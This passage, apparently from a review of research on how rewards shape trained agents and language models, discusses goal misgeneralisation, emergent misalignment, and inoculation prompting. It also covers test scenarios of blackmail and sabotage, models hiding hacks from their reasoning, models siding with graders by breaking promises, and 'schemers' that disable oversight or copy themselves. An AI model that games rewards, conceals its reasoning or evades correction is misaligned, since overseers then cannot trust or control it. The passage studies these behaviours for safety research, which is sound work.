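Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved two theorems about this, one of which concerns ordinary training, which aims for a high average return over a fixed mixture of levels. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. An agent that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once an agent is within 0.02 of the best possible average, this agent qualifies, even though it may fail in almost every level it encounters later. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce such an agent, because that depends on which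 policies the learning algorithm tends to find.

The other theorem is about an agent whose worst-case regret is within 0.02 of the lowest achievable. A perfect agent that can see which level it is in has no regret on any level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. The trained agent's average regret is therefore at most 0.02 on any mixture of levels the adversary could have chosen, even if the agent meets that mixture only after training. The guarantee does not cover levels the adversary could not have chosen.

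The researchers tested the idea in three grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner of the maze. In another, it was usually on a dish, so the agent might learn to look for the dish instead. The third was a version of the keys and chests. In the corner and key worlds, ordinary training produced the wrong goal unless about 10% of the levels distinguished the wrong goal from the right one. In the dish world, 1% was enough. With regret-based training, 1% was also enough in the corner world, and some versions needed even fewer of these levels. The most advanced version learned the right goal in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals.

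That version had two advantages. It could edit levels to produce more like the ones with high regret. It was also given the best possible return in each level by a separate program that solved the maze exactly, which nobody could do for most real tasks.

A more realistic version estimates the best possible return in a level from the highest return the agent has achieved there. With the keys and chests, this did worse than ordinary training. The levels that distinguish the goals have many keys and few chests, so the agent rarely gets a high return in them by luck. The adversary therefore underestimates how much better the agent could do, and it skips the levels that the agent most needs to train on.

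The adversary also has to find useful levels. The simpler version can only reuse levels from the normal mixture, so it fails when useful ones are very rare or missing. The version that edits levels can succeed even when the mixture contains none, but only if its edits can create them, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner.

Finally, the method needs a reward function that is correct in unusual levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this, but they note that designers' reward functions may be wrong in those levels. An adversary that looks for unusual levels would then train the agent on the incorrect rewards more than ordinary training would.

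## How the same reward teaches language models different dispositions

The maze agents began with random connections and learned only from their mazes and rewards. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing before reinforcement learning starts. It can produce honest answers, rude ones and lies before it receives any reward.

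Developers train these models in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in books, web pages, code and other documents. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, partly by giving it good answers to imitate and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and another program scores them.

GRPO, a common algorithm for the reinforcement learning part, has the model write several answers to the same problem and compares their rewards. In simplified form,

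advantage = reward for this answer − average reward for the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a programming problem, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passes automatic tests and 0 if it fails. If two attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so those two have an advantage of 0.75 and the other six have −0.25. If one of the two solved the problem and the other exploited a flaw in the tests, the algorithm strengthens both equally. If all eight attempts pass, or none do, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them. Reward can therefore strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally, and that depends heavily on its pre-training.

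### Characters learned from text

Pre-training also affects what else changes when reward strengthens a behaviour, because certain behaviours tend to go together in human writing. For example, a character who cheats in one chapter is more likely to lie in the next. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) build a theory of post-training on this pattern in *The Persona Selection Model*. All three work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and they credit the basic idea to earlier writers.

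To predict how a story continues, a model has to represent what its characters believe and want. According to the theory, pre-training therefore teaches the model to simulate many characters, or "personas", including real people, fictional characters and science-fiction robots. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, called the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the chatbot behaves. Training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer in that situation, so one can predict what the example will teach by asking what that character is like.

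In the strictest version of this idea, each training example works like evidence about who is speaking. Suppose the model starts with a 99% probability that the Assistant is a conscientious programmer and a 1% probability that it is a malicious one. A conscientious programmer puts a security hole in someone's code unasked one time in 1,000, and a malicious one does so half the time. After one such example, the probability of a malicious programmer is

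(0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83

Suppose the user had asked for insecure code to use in a class on security. Both kinds of programmer would write it nine times out of ten, so the example is no evidence of which kind wrote it, and the probability stays at 1%. The code and any reward for it are the same with or without this request.

These numbers are invented, but Jan Betley and colleagues found much the same pattern in 2025. They further trained (fine-tuned) models on examples of insecure code that nobody had asked for. The models then expressed hostility towards people and gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects. This effect is known as emergent misalignment. The same code did not seem to have this effect when the requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. Marks and colleagues compare the difference to that between praising a child for bullying and praising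 a child for playing a bully in a school play.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that grew stronger when fine-tuning made the model misaligned. Adjusting this pattern could increase or reduce the misbehaviour. The pattern was also active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary documents, so the fine-tuning seems to have strengthened something the model had already learned in pre-training.

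Some model behaviour looks nothing like a human character's. Models have produced answers that put 9.11 above 9.9, and certain strings of gibberish can make them answer requests they normally refuse. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the model playing its character badly, just as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write a scientist who gets it wrong. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any odd behaviour could be explained as a bad performance.

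They are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the theory covers. AlphaZero learned to pursue wins without any human character to draw on, so enough reinforcement learning might produce similar goal-directed behaviour in a language model. In one of their experiments, a user's message described a coin flip that would decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 readily does and a harmful one. The message stopped just before the result, so the model had to complete the user's words rather than write as the Assistant. It gave the outcome that led to the readily accepted task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across many variants of the experiment, the model before post-training usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances. Either the Assistant's preferences had affected what the model wrote for other speakers, or the model had acquired preferences that don't belong to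 any one character.

They also imagine a chatbot trained to keep users talking, which learns a simple rule for switching between characters until one holds the user's attention. None of the characters would aim to keep people talking, but the system as a whole would, so the chatbot could still surprise someone who understood every character perfectly.

### Hacking with permission

The theory makes the risky prediction that when a model earns the same reward for the same trick in reinforcement learning, the effects on its other behavior will depend on what the trick implies about the character who used it.

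Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in November 2025, in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks whose tests could be cheated, and the models learned to cheat. In situations unrelated to passing tests, the same models also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to go along with their training. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour mostly did not appear. Changing the instructions this way was the most reliable remedy the researchers tried.

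Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the comparison with an openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would usually fail. The model could pass by, for example, ending the program before the tests ran or copying the expected outputs into its code. Its instructions hinted at these tricks.

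In one condition, the model got only the hints. In another, the instructions also said that passing the tests was its only goal and that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". A control condition closed the loopholes, so hacking earned no reward. Each condition had five training runs.

Afterwards, an automated auditor put each model through 101 varied scenarios and scored it on eight kinds of misconduct. Two more scenarios tested whether the model would coerce someone in order to block a monitoring system and whether it would frame a colleague. The overall score was the average of these ten measures, and higher scores were worse. Models that had hacked without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36, and their scores rose around the time they started hacking. Models that had hacked with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

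A sentence or two in the instructions therefore changed what the model learned from being rewarded for hacking. Five runs per condition is respectable for this kind of experiment, but all of them used one model and one set of problems. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute built similar tasks and found no measurable benefit from giving the models they tested permission to hack. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* provides evidence from another company's models that misbehaviour spreads. It reports that a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned to hack became more deceptive about its use of tools as reinforcement learning went on, while a version that didn't hack became less so.

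### Changing what the model has read

Permission has to be in the instructions throughout training. Jose and Stastny tested whether a model could get the same protection from documents it read beforehand. They generated about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix faults, and trained the model on them before reinforcement learning.

At first this seemed to work. The model described reward hacking favorably, kept to this view when challenged in a debate, and judged its own hacks more leniently. But after the same reinforcement learning, without the sentences giving permission, it behaved worse than the models trained without the documents. It scored between 0.37 and 0.55 across four runs, and even its best run was worse than their worst. Some of this difference existed before any reward, because the documents alone made the model behave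 worse in the monitoring scenario, but the difference remained when the researchers excluded that scenario.

They suspect that the documents strengthened a link between hacking and bad character that the model had learned in pre-training. Even if this guess is wrong, the result is a useful warning, because the model's statements about hacking were a poor guide to what it would learn from hacking.

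A different set of 19,000 documents, which described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, had a more predictable effect. The model had no particular reason to make this connection before. Learning to hack hardly changed an ordinary model's answers to ethical questions, and the documents alone also had little effect. But a model trained on the documents gave noticeably more answers based on consequences after learning to hack, although no reward had ever depended on ethics.

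This is a direct case of one reward teaching different things. Both models got the same problems and the same scores for passing, but they developed different ethical leanings because of the documents they had been trained on beforehand. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, although two sets of documents and one model are limited evidence for a general rule.

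### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

Two groups introduced this method of giving permission, called inoculation prompting, in October 2025. Both tested it on fine-tuning, in which a model imitates fixed examples instead of learning from rewards. One group added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to examples of insecure code and removed it after training. The models then rarely misbehaved when given ordinary instructions.

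The models had still learned the misbehaviour, however. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that telling such a model "You are evil" easily brought it back. Instructions that merely mentioned writing insecure code, or even secure code, also brought it back to some degree.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with several other remedies. They asked fine-tuned models open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and counted misaligned answers. Then they asked the same questions with a cue from training, such as an instruction to format the answer like code.

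| Training | Model | Misaligned answers without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same mixture | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1% |

The last row covers training on insecure code written for a legitimate request. This training was still harmful when a question resembled the training requests, although the legitimate request had seemed to prevent that. GPT-4o showed hardly any of this effect. Training on good chat answers after the insecure code worked much better than mixing the two, but did not remove the problem completely.

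The cues can be superficial. Dubiński and colleagues trained models from examples to answer as Hitler when a question came in a particular format, and inoculated them during training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". After training, most of the models almost never gave the name Hitler without that instruction, but did so nearly every time with it. Telling them never to adopt an unexpected character also brought the persona back in many cases. Models from some training runs responded to a given cue 90% of the time, while models from other runs never did. When the inoculation was worded differently, the models responded only to close copies of it.

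Reinforcement learning might cause less of this, because a model learns from its own answers, which already suit its instructions. To approximate reinforcement learning, the researchers had GPT-4.1 give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculating instruction, then trained it on those answers. When later given the exact instruction, the model produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Similar or opposite instructions no longer had any effect. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B, and including written reasoning in the examples reduced the problem without removing it. Reinforcement learning does not rule the problem out, since MacDiarmid's group saw misbehaviour survive in some contexts after they tried to correct a hacking model with ordinary chat training.

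Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", characters that appear only in certain settings. The idea fits their results, but it makes the persona theory less useful for prediction, because a change of format could bring out a character other than the usual one, and developers can't test every format.

### Teaching the reasons

The opposite approach is to train a model on good behaviour and see how far it spreads. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, the model acted as an agent with a strong goal and could pursue it through misconduct such as blackmail, sabotage or framing someone. Claude Sonnet 4 took the opportunity in 22% of cases.

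Training the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate of bad behavior only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Nearly three times as much of this training material lowered it to about 1%.

Conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice worked equally well with about 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 85 million in the set of near-copies. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate automated audit, which covered many other kinds of situation. Training directly on cases like the test had not reduced misbehaviour on audits of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on near-copies of the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than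 Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

Giving advice had little effect by itself, and most of the benefit came from the quality of the answers. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the advice reduced misbehaviour only to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues think the explanations made the difference, but better answers can differ from worse ones in many other ways.

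Researchers also looked at the model's starting point. In one scenario, Claude misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behaviour was partly tied to the Claude character. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

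The improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning. The researchers gave four versions of a smaller model the same kind of training, and the three that had already been trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage over the fourth throughout. In the example with two options, learners with the same rewards came to behave alike again after more experience, but these models did not in the amount of training they were given.

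Documents worked for Kutasov and colleagues but failed for Jose and Stastny, probably in part because the tasks were different. In Kutasov and colleagues' work at Anthropic, reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Jose and Stastny rewarded hacking and used documents to try to prevent one of its side effects. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to prevent reward hacking when the training encourages it.

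Anthropic's own researchers do not treat the successes as typical. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, in which the first and most obvious remedy also changed behaviour only in narrow contexts. Researchers found the methods that did generalise through a long search over many versions of the training data, so these methods are better evidence that broad generalisation is possible than that a developer should expect it.

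### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can sometimes see when a model is taking a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning too.

A model penalised for taking shortcuts can avoid the penalty by not taking them, or by taking them without mentioning them in its reasoning. If the scoring program detects shortcuts mainly from the reasoning, it penalises neither behaviour, and the unmentioned shortcut may also earn the reward for passing the task.

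During training, the model mentioned its hacks less often in its reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions.

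If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of which the model's reasoning didn't mention, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. The number of mentioned hacks would have fallen from 89 to about 80, so anyone relying on the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. The model still mentioned most of its hacks, though, so the drop in vocabulary overstates how far it had stopped disclosing them.

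In a comparable run in which the scoring program could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so newer models may be more able to hack without mentioning it.

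### What the comparisons hold constant

In the Gemini case, unlike the others, the penalty was part of the reward, so the two runs had different reward functions. The case shows how a reward can fail to separate two dispositions, but not how one reward can produce both. The best evidence for the latter comes from the experiments on hacking, where the scoring rule stayed the same while the instructions or what the model had read earlier changed.

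Even there, more than one thing changed. A model with permission to hack writes different attempts from the beginning and may start hacking sooner, so it is rewarded for different text. It could have learned something different because the permission changed what the hacks implied, or because it practised on different examples. Betley's experiment avoids this problem by using the same insecure code with two kinds of request, but its models were imitating examples and had no reward function. To hold both the reward and the answers constant, researchers could record the attempts and rewards from one reinforcement learning run and train two copies of a model on them with different instructions.

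The instructions are also absent after training. A model that hacked with permission may then behave well because it learned that hacking was harmless, or because it learned to misbehave only when it sees similar instructions. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to compare it with a model trained with an equally distinctive instruction that gives no permission. Dubiński's results suggest that the second explanation accounts for at least some of the good behaviour, since instructions with a similar form but the opposite meaning could bring the misbehaviour back.

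The experiments on earlier reading have a similar weakness. The documents about hacking made the model learn to hack faster and changed its behaviour before it received any reward, so they altered more than its attitude to hacking. This objection applies less to the documents about ethics, because their effect appeared only after the model had learned to hack. But they don't establish that the model was choosing a character. It may have learned to associate hacking with a certain style of ethical answer, as the maze agents learned to link some colours and shapes with reward more readily than others. Both explanations predict the same result here, and both depend on what the model had read as well as what was rewarded.

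## Whether trained agents pursue reward, and how to predict what they pursue

The language models that cheated on programming tests earned a lot of reward, but this doesn't show that they were pursuing it. A model might cheat because it expects a high score, because it has learned a habit of exploiting tests, or because a high score serves some other aim. These causes can produce exactly the same behaviour during training but different behaviour once the model is deployed and nobody is scoring it.

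### Where reward enters

Alex Turner made the best-known case that trained agents need not want reward in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The argument starts from what a learning algorithm does with a reward. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the ancestor of GRPO and of most other methods for training language models by reinforcement. After each action, it changes the policy by

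change in θ = α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

- π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and θ stands for the policy's parameters.
- ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely.
- R is the return that followed, and b is a baseline, such as the average return. (GRPO's "advantage" is a version of R − b.)
- α is the learning rate.

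Suppose a cleaning robot has a single parameter, x, and picks up litter with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x). At x = 0 it does so half the time, and the last term of the update formula is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With α = 0.5 and b = 0, picking up litter for a reward of 1 raises x by 0.25, so the robot then picks up litter 56% of the time. A reward of 2 would have raised x by 0.5 and the probability to 62%.

Reward multiplies the size of each training step, but the policy does not take it as input. Once x has reached 5, the robot picks up litter 99% of the time, and it would keep doing so even if someone deleted the reward function.

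A real robot's network has millions of parameters, and the update strengthens the ones that contributed to the action, perhaps those that spot litter, steer towards it and close the gripper. In Turner's phrase, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", but it doesn't automatically add a desire for reward. Suppose the robot later discovers that a person presses a button to reward it. It can work out that if it pressed the button itself, the reward would make it press buttons more often. But Turner sees no reason why it should want that, because its training has strengthened responses to litter, not to buttons.

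Thoughts about reward could still be reinforced by accident. Someone who bites into a pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be may come to care a little more about reward. Turner accepts this, but points out that a robot working in a blue room could equally come to care about blue walls. The comparison is less convincing when training covers many different tasks, because the walls change between tasks and the reward doesn't. Turner concedes that thinking about reward might then be reinforced by all of them.

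Training selects just as strongly for aiming at something that always accompanies reward as for aiming at reward itself. This answers the common objection that agents that aim at reward should win out because training selects for high reward. If a maze agent gets reward only for reaching a red object, an agent that aims for red things gets as much reward as one that aims for reward. Similarly, evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but hardly any animal aims to do so.

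Turner's conclusion is about what mainly drives an agent. Turner uses "reward optimizer" to mean an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. People sometimes have this kind of preference. Turner guesses that most would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. Trained agents might also care about reward to some extent without putting it first.

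### Agents that plan

In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the environment.

AlphaZero plans, and one critic argued that it plainly pursues reward. The longer its search runs, the more its choices depend on the results of finished games and the less on its network's estimates. Programs like this also ignore everything that doesn't affect the result. A Go program that is ahead will give away points to make its win slightly safer, because its reward depends on whether it wins and not on the margin. Turner answered that, in practice, most of AlphaZero's strength comes from its trained network, which may assign high value to things that were only correlated with winning in the past.

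Each description seems accurate for a different amount of search. Unlimited search still would not make AlphaZero a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because its model of the world contains only the board. It can search for a won position, which completes the task, but not for a way to change the number that the computer records afterwards.

An agent whose model of the world included its own training could take that training into account. People and capable AI agents plan with broad models of the world, so restricting the argument to model-free methods is a large limitation. Some researchers expect agents to aim at reward more directly as their planning improves, and think people fall short of this mainly because they are bad at adding up distant rewards. Another possible reason is that a planner judges outcomes by its learned values, as the man who turned down a lifetime of bliss for the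 sake of nuclear disarmament seems to have done. How closely these values match the reward function depends on how long they keep updating.

Turner has since acknowledged a further difficulty with language models. In 2022 he assumed that an agent would learn to care about litter long before it had any idea of reward. But a language model is trained on text about reward, graders and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins, so that later training can strengthen thoughts about reward that the model already has. The text also includes many predictions that clever AI systems will want reward, and the model may learn to play that character.

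When language models began to cheat on tests, many people concluded that Turner had been wrong. Turner replied that "reward hacking" can mean either finding a solution the developers did not intend, such as copying the expected outputs into the code, or pursuing the reward signal itself, such as rewriting the reward function to give a higher number. Nearly all the known cases were of the first kind. Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model practised a series of lesser exploits and could then edit its own reward function. It did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. But that model dates from 2024, and the low rate might also mean that it seldom came up with the idea.

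Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a full reward optimizer. The prediction would be wrong if this training produced a model that, across varied tasks, chose a higher reward signal over finishing the task more than 70% of the time and interfered with the signal to raise it.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

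A model that pursues high scores and one that pursues good work behave alike as long as good work earns high scores. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their answers. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it thinks the grader rewards. This definition is broader than Turner's because it includes a model that pursues high scores only as a means to something else.

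Telling a model directly what its grader likes doesn't work well, because models often recognise the statement as a test and do what the tester appears to want. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained each model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers, so that it would learn the belief about the grader as background knowledge. The documents described what people or graders preferred but never how an AI had behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

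They began with choices of programming style that make no difference to whether code works, such as single or double quotation marks. A model that learns that its grader likes double quotes might start using them to please the grader. But it might also assume that users like them too, and use them to please the users. To rule this out, the documents set the two against each other. In one copy of the model, the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single ones. In another copy, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

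gap = (rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them) − (rate of double quotes when users prefer them)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against an imaginary European law, and compared these other parties with one another.

They first tried the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, it correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards pleasing the grader. The researchers attributed this to weak training and to the original model's lean towards the grader. That is plausible, but it suggests the method is more trustworthy for comparing two versions of a model than for judging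 one alone.

The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved copies) from one long run of reinforcement learning on OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while the gaps between the other parties changed little. The increase was clear on two of the four main task sets and uneven on the other two.

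After the experiment with quotation marks, Højmark and colleagues tested a more serious behavior, breaking a promise. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using the tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks and a leadership that wanted honesty. The other set described a grader that rewarded honesty and a leadership that wanted finished tasks. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

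| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any documents, so learning that the grader wanted finished tasks hardly changed its behavior. Learning that the grader wanted honesty changed it much more. A developer who saw only the 9% might think the model had become honest, when it was adapting to its grader. The checkpoints differed similarly in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

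*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, gives an example from a late checkpoint. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. The account also describes two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to hack. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points to 86 in a model based on gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in a Kimi K2.5 model that had learned to hack less strongly.

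If later checkpoints sided with the grader simply because they were better at absorbing the documents, the other gaps should have widened too, and they didn't. A bigger limitation is that the upward trend comes from a single training run, without the safety training that OpenAI would normally add, so the trend may be weaker or stronger in other models. Newer models show signs of something related. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found Claude Fable 5 representing more and less hackable environments differently. Suppressing its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

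The experiment weakens the 2022 argument without refuting it. An agent can earn reward without representing it, as Turner argued, but these models represented their grader and acted on what they believed about it. When the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint usually kept its promise and left the task unfinished, which comes close to preferring reward to a finished task. But the documents may also have made honesty seem more important in general. The experiment also did not test Turner's prediction, which is about models that interfere with the reward signal itself.

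### Which motives gain influence

In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research proposed the behavioural selection model, a way to predict an agent's motives without assuming an answer to this debate. In this model, an agent contains many "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what it does. One might be a habit of grabbing nearby litter, and another a tendency to do whatever seems likely to raise the score. A pattern gains influence when it causes behaviour that training then strengthens. To predict which patterns will be influential after training, one asks what each would make the agent do and how much that behaviour would help the pattern persist through training.

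Their main example is a coding agent. Its reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model, which estimates how much a person would like the answer. Suppose there are ten tests, one of which is faulty and accepts only a wrong result. The reward model gives up to 5 points and scores confident summaries higher, even when the confidence isn't justified. Five attempts at the task, each from a different motive, might earn the following rewards (the numbers are invented).

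| Motive behind the attempt | Tests passed | Reward-model score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write correct code and describe it honestly | 9 | 3 | 12 | −2 |
| Pass every test | 10 | 3 | 13 | −1 |
| Get as much reward as possible | 10 | 5 | 15 | +1 |
| Gain power later by looking good now | 10 | 5 | 15 | +1 |
| Pass every test and write summaries that please | 10 | 5 | 15 | +1 |

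The average reward is 14, so training weakens the motive the developers wanted and strengthens the last three equally. More training on this task would never favor one of those three over the others, because they all lead to the same program and summary.

After training, an agent that wants reward will probably keep doing whatever would score well, partly because it can't be sure that training is over. Developers can exploit this by making a believable offer of high reward for something harmful. The agent should accept, which would reveal that it wants reward. A similar agent that wants to keep its influence, rather than to get reward, would refuse because it knows that developers would retrain an agent that accepted. Mallen and Shlegeris call both kinds "fitness-seekers" and consider them relatively controllable, since their behaviour follows the incentives that people set.

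An agent that wants power later is a "schemer". Its final aim could be almost anything, because most long-term aims are easier to achieve with power. It behaves well in training so that developers will deploy it, and once deployed it may try to disable oversight or influence how its successors are trained. It also has reasons to take risks that a fitness-seeker would avoid, such as copying itself to another computer. Taking these risks could get it caught and retrained, so schemers may do slightly worse under selection than the table suggests.

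The agent with a patchwork of narrow motives (a "kludge") is the hardest to describe in general. In familiar work it should behave much as in training, special-casing tests and writing flattering summaries. In unfamiliar work its motives may not apply, or may conflict. Each new training environment that the patchwork handles badly favors a more general motive, such as wanting reward. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward, in which case a few narrow motives would be enough.

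Selection doesn't favor one motive over another that fits equally well, so the rest of the prediction depends on which motives a network is likely to develop. That depends partly on pre-training and on how simple each motive is to represent. Wanting reward may also be quicker than scheming, because a schemer has to work out each time why reward is useful. Mallen and Shlegeris add that there are vastly more possible long-term aims than ways of seeking fitness, which might make schemers more likely. One reader objected that such counting is meaningless without an account of what neural networks learn easily. This is much the same as Thorstad's objection to counting reward functions, and it is just as persuasive, since Brown and Young's maze agents learned some goals far more readily than others.

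The model also assumes that training has had time to find the behaviour that gets the most reward. A coding agent that gets caught the first few times it tries a hack may never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded. If this happens often, an agent's motives depend on a long series of chance events early in training, and Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their model would then be little use.

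Their main caveat is that the model leaves out reflection. An agent that thinks about its own aims may revise them, and agents that share notes or a memory may pick up aims from one another, much as people do from their culture. In a later clarification, Mallen wrote that reflection might be the most important cause of AI motives. The model is therefore most useful for intensively trained agents that have little opportunity to revise their aims.

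The model does at least lead to testable predictions. When it appeared, one reader suggested rewarding arbitrary behaviour to see whether an agent would go along with it, and guessed that the late o3 checkpoint would do so unusually readily. Højmark and colleagues' results the following July fit that guess well.

### Can better rewards steer an agent?

If flawed rewards strengthen the wrong motives, an obvious remedy is to improve the rewards. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose a way to do this for agents that learn mainly by acting in the world over months or years.

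They object to rewards in which a person judges an action before seeing its results. An expert who scores a cake recipe by reading it will mark down a good idea that looks odd. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences, such as whether people found the cake tasty. For an agent that helps someone get fit, the reward might be

reward = w₁ × heart-rate improvement + w₂ × hours of sleep + w₃ × steps taken

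A neural network would choose the measurements and their weights to suit the user's request. If the user was unhappy with the results, their feedback would adjust the network. The agent would learn a lot from plentiful measurements, while a small amount of human feedback kept those measurements in line with what the user wanted.

Silver and Sutton think an adaptable reward function could make agents safer in some ways. People already revise the targets they set for one another when they notice someone gaming them, and a reward function could be revised similarly. If an agent making paperclips began to cause distress, the reward would change long before the agent had used up the Earth's resources. They also say that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, and that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act on their own for long periods.

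Steven Byrnes answered them the same month in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful AI may well learn this way, but thinks the plan for steering it would fail. An agent could raise the user's step count by attaching their fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing them to exercise. Making the weights adjustable doesn't help if every setting has such a flaw. Byrnes compares a reward function with a hundred adjustable weights to "a 100-dimensional snake pit". User feedback doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent can get good feedback by pressuring or deceiving the user.

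Developers routinely correct faults like these by watching the agent, switching it off and changing the reward. Byrnes expects this to keep working until agents can plan well enough to foresee the correction. An agent pursuing more steps on the tracker would then try to avoid being switched off, and would hide what it was doing. Silver and Sutton's comparison with people has the same weakness, since people who game a target often hide this from whoever sets it.

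These examples reflect a more general argument about rewards that depend only on outward behaviour. A penalty for stealing is in practice a penalty for getting caught stealing. Suppose a theft brings a reward of 1, and detection brings a penalty of 10. If the chance of detection is q, the theft is worth 1 − 10q on average, so the reward function favours any theft with less than a 10% chance of detection. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers this threshold to 1%, and closer supervision raises the chance of detection. Both changes make fewer thefts worthwhile, but neither makes the reward function favour honesty for its own sake.

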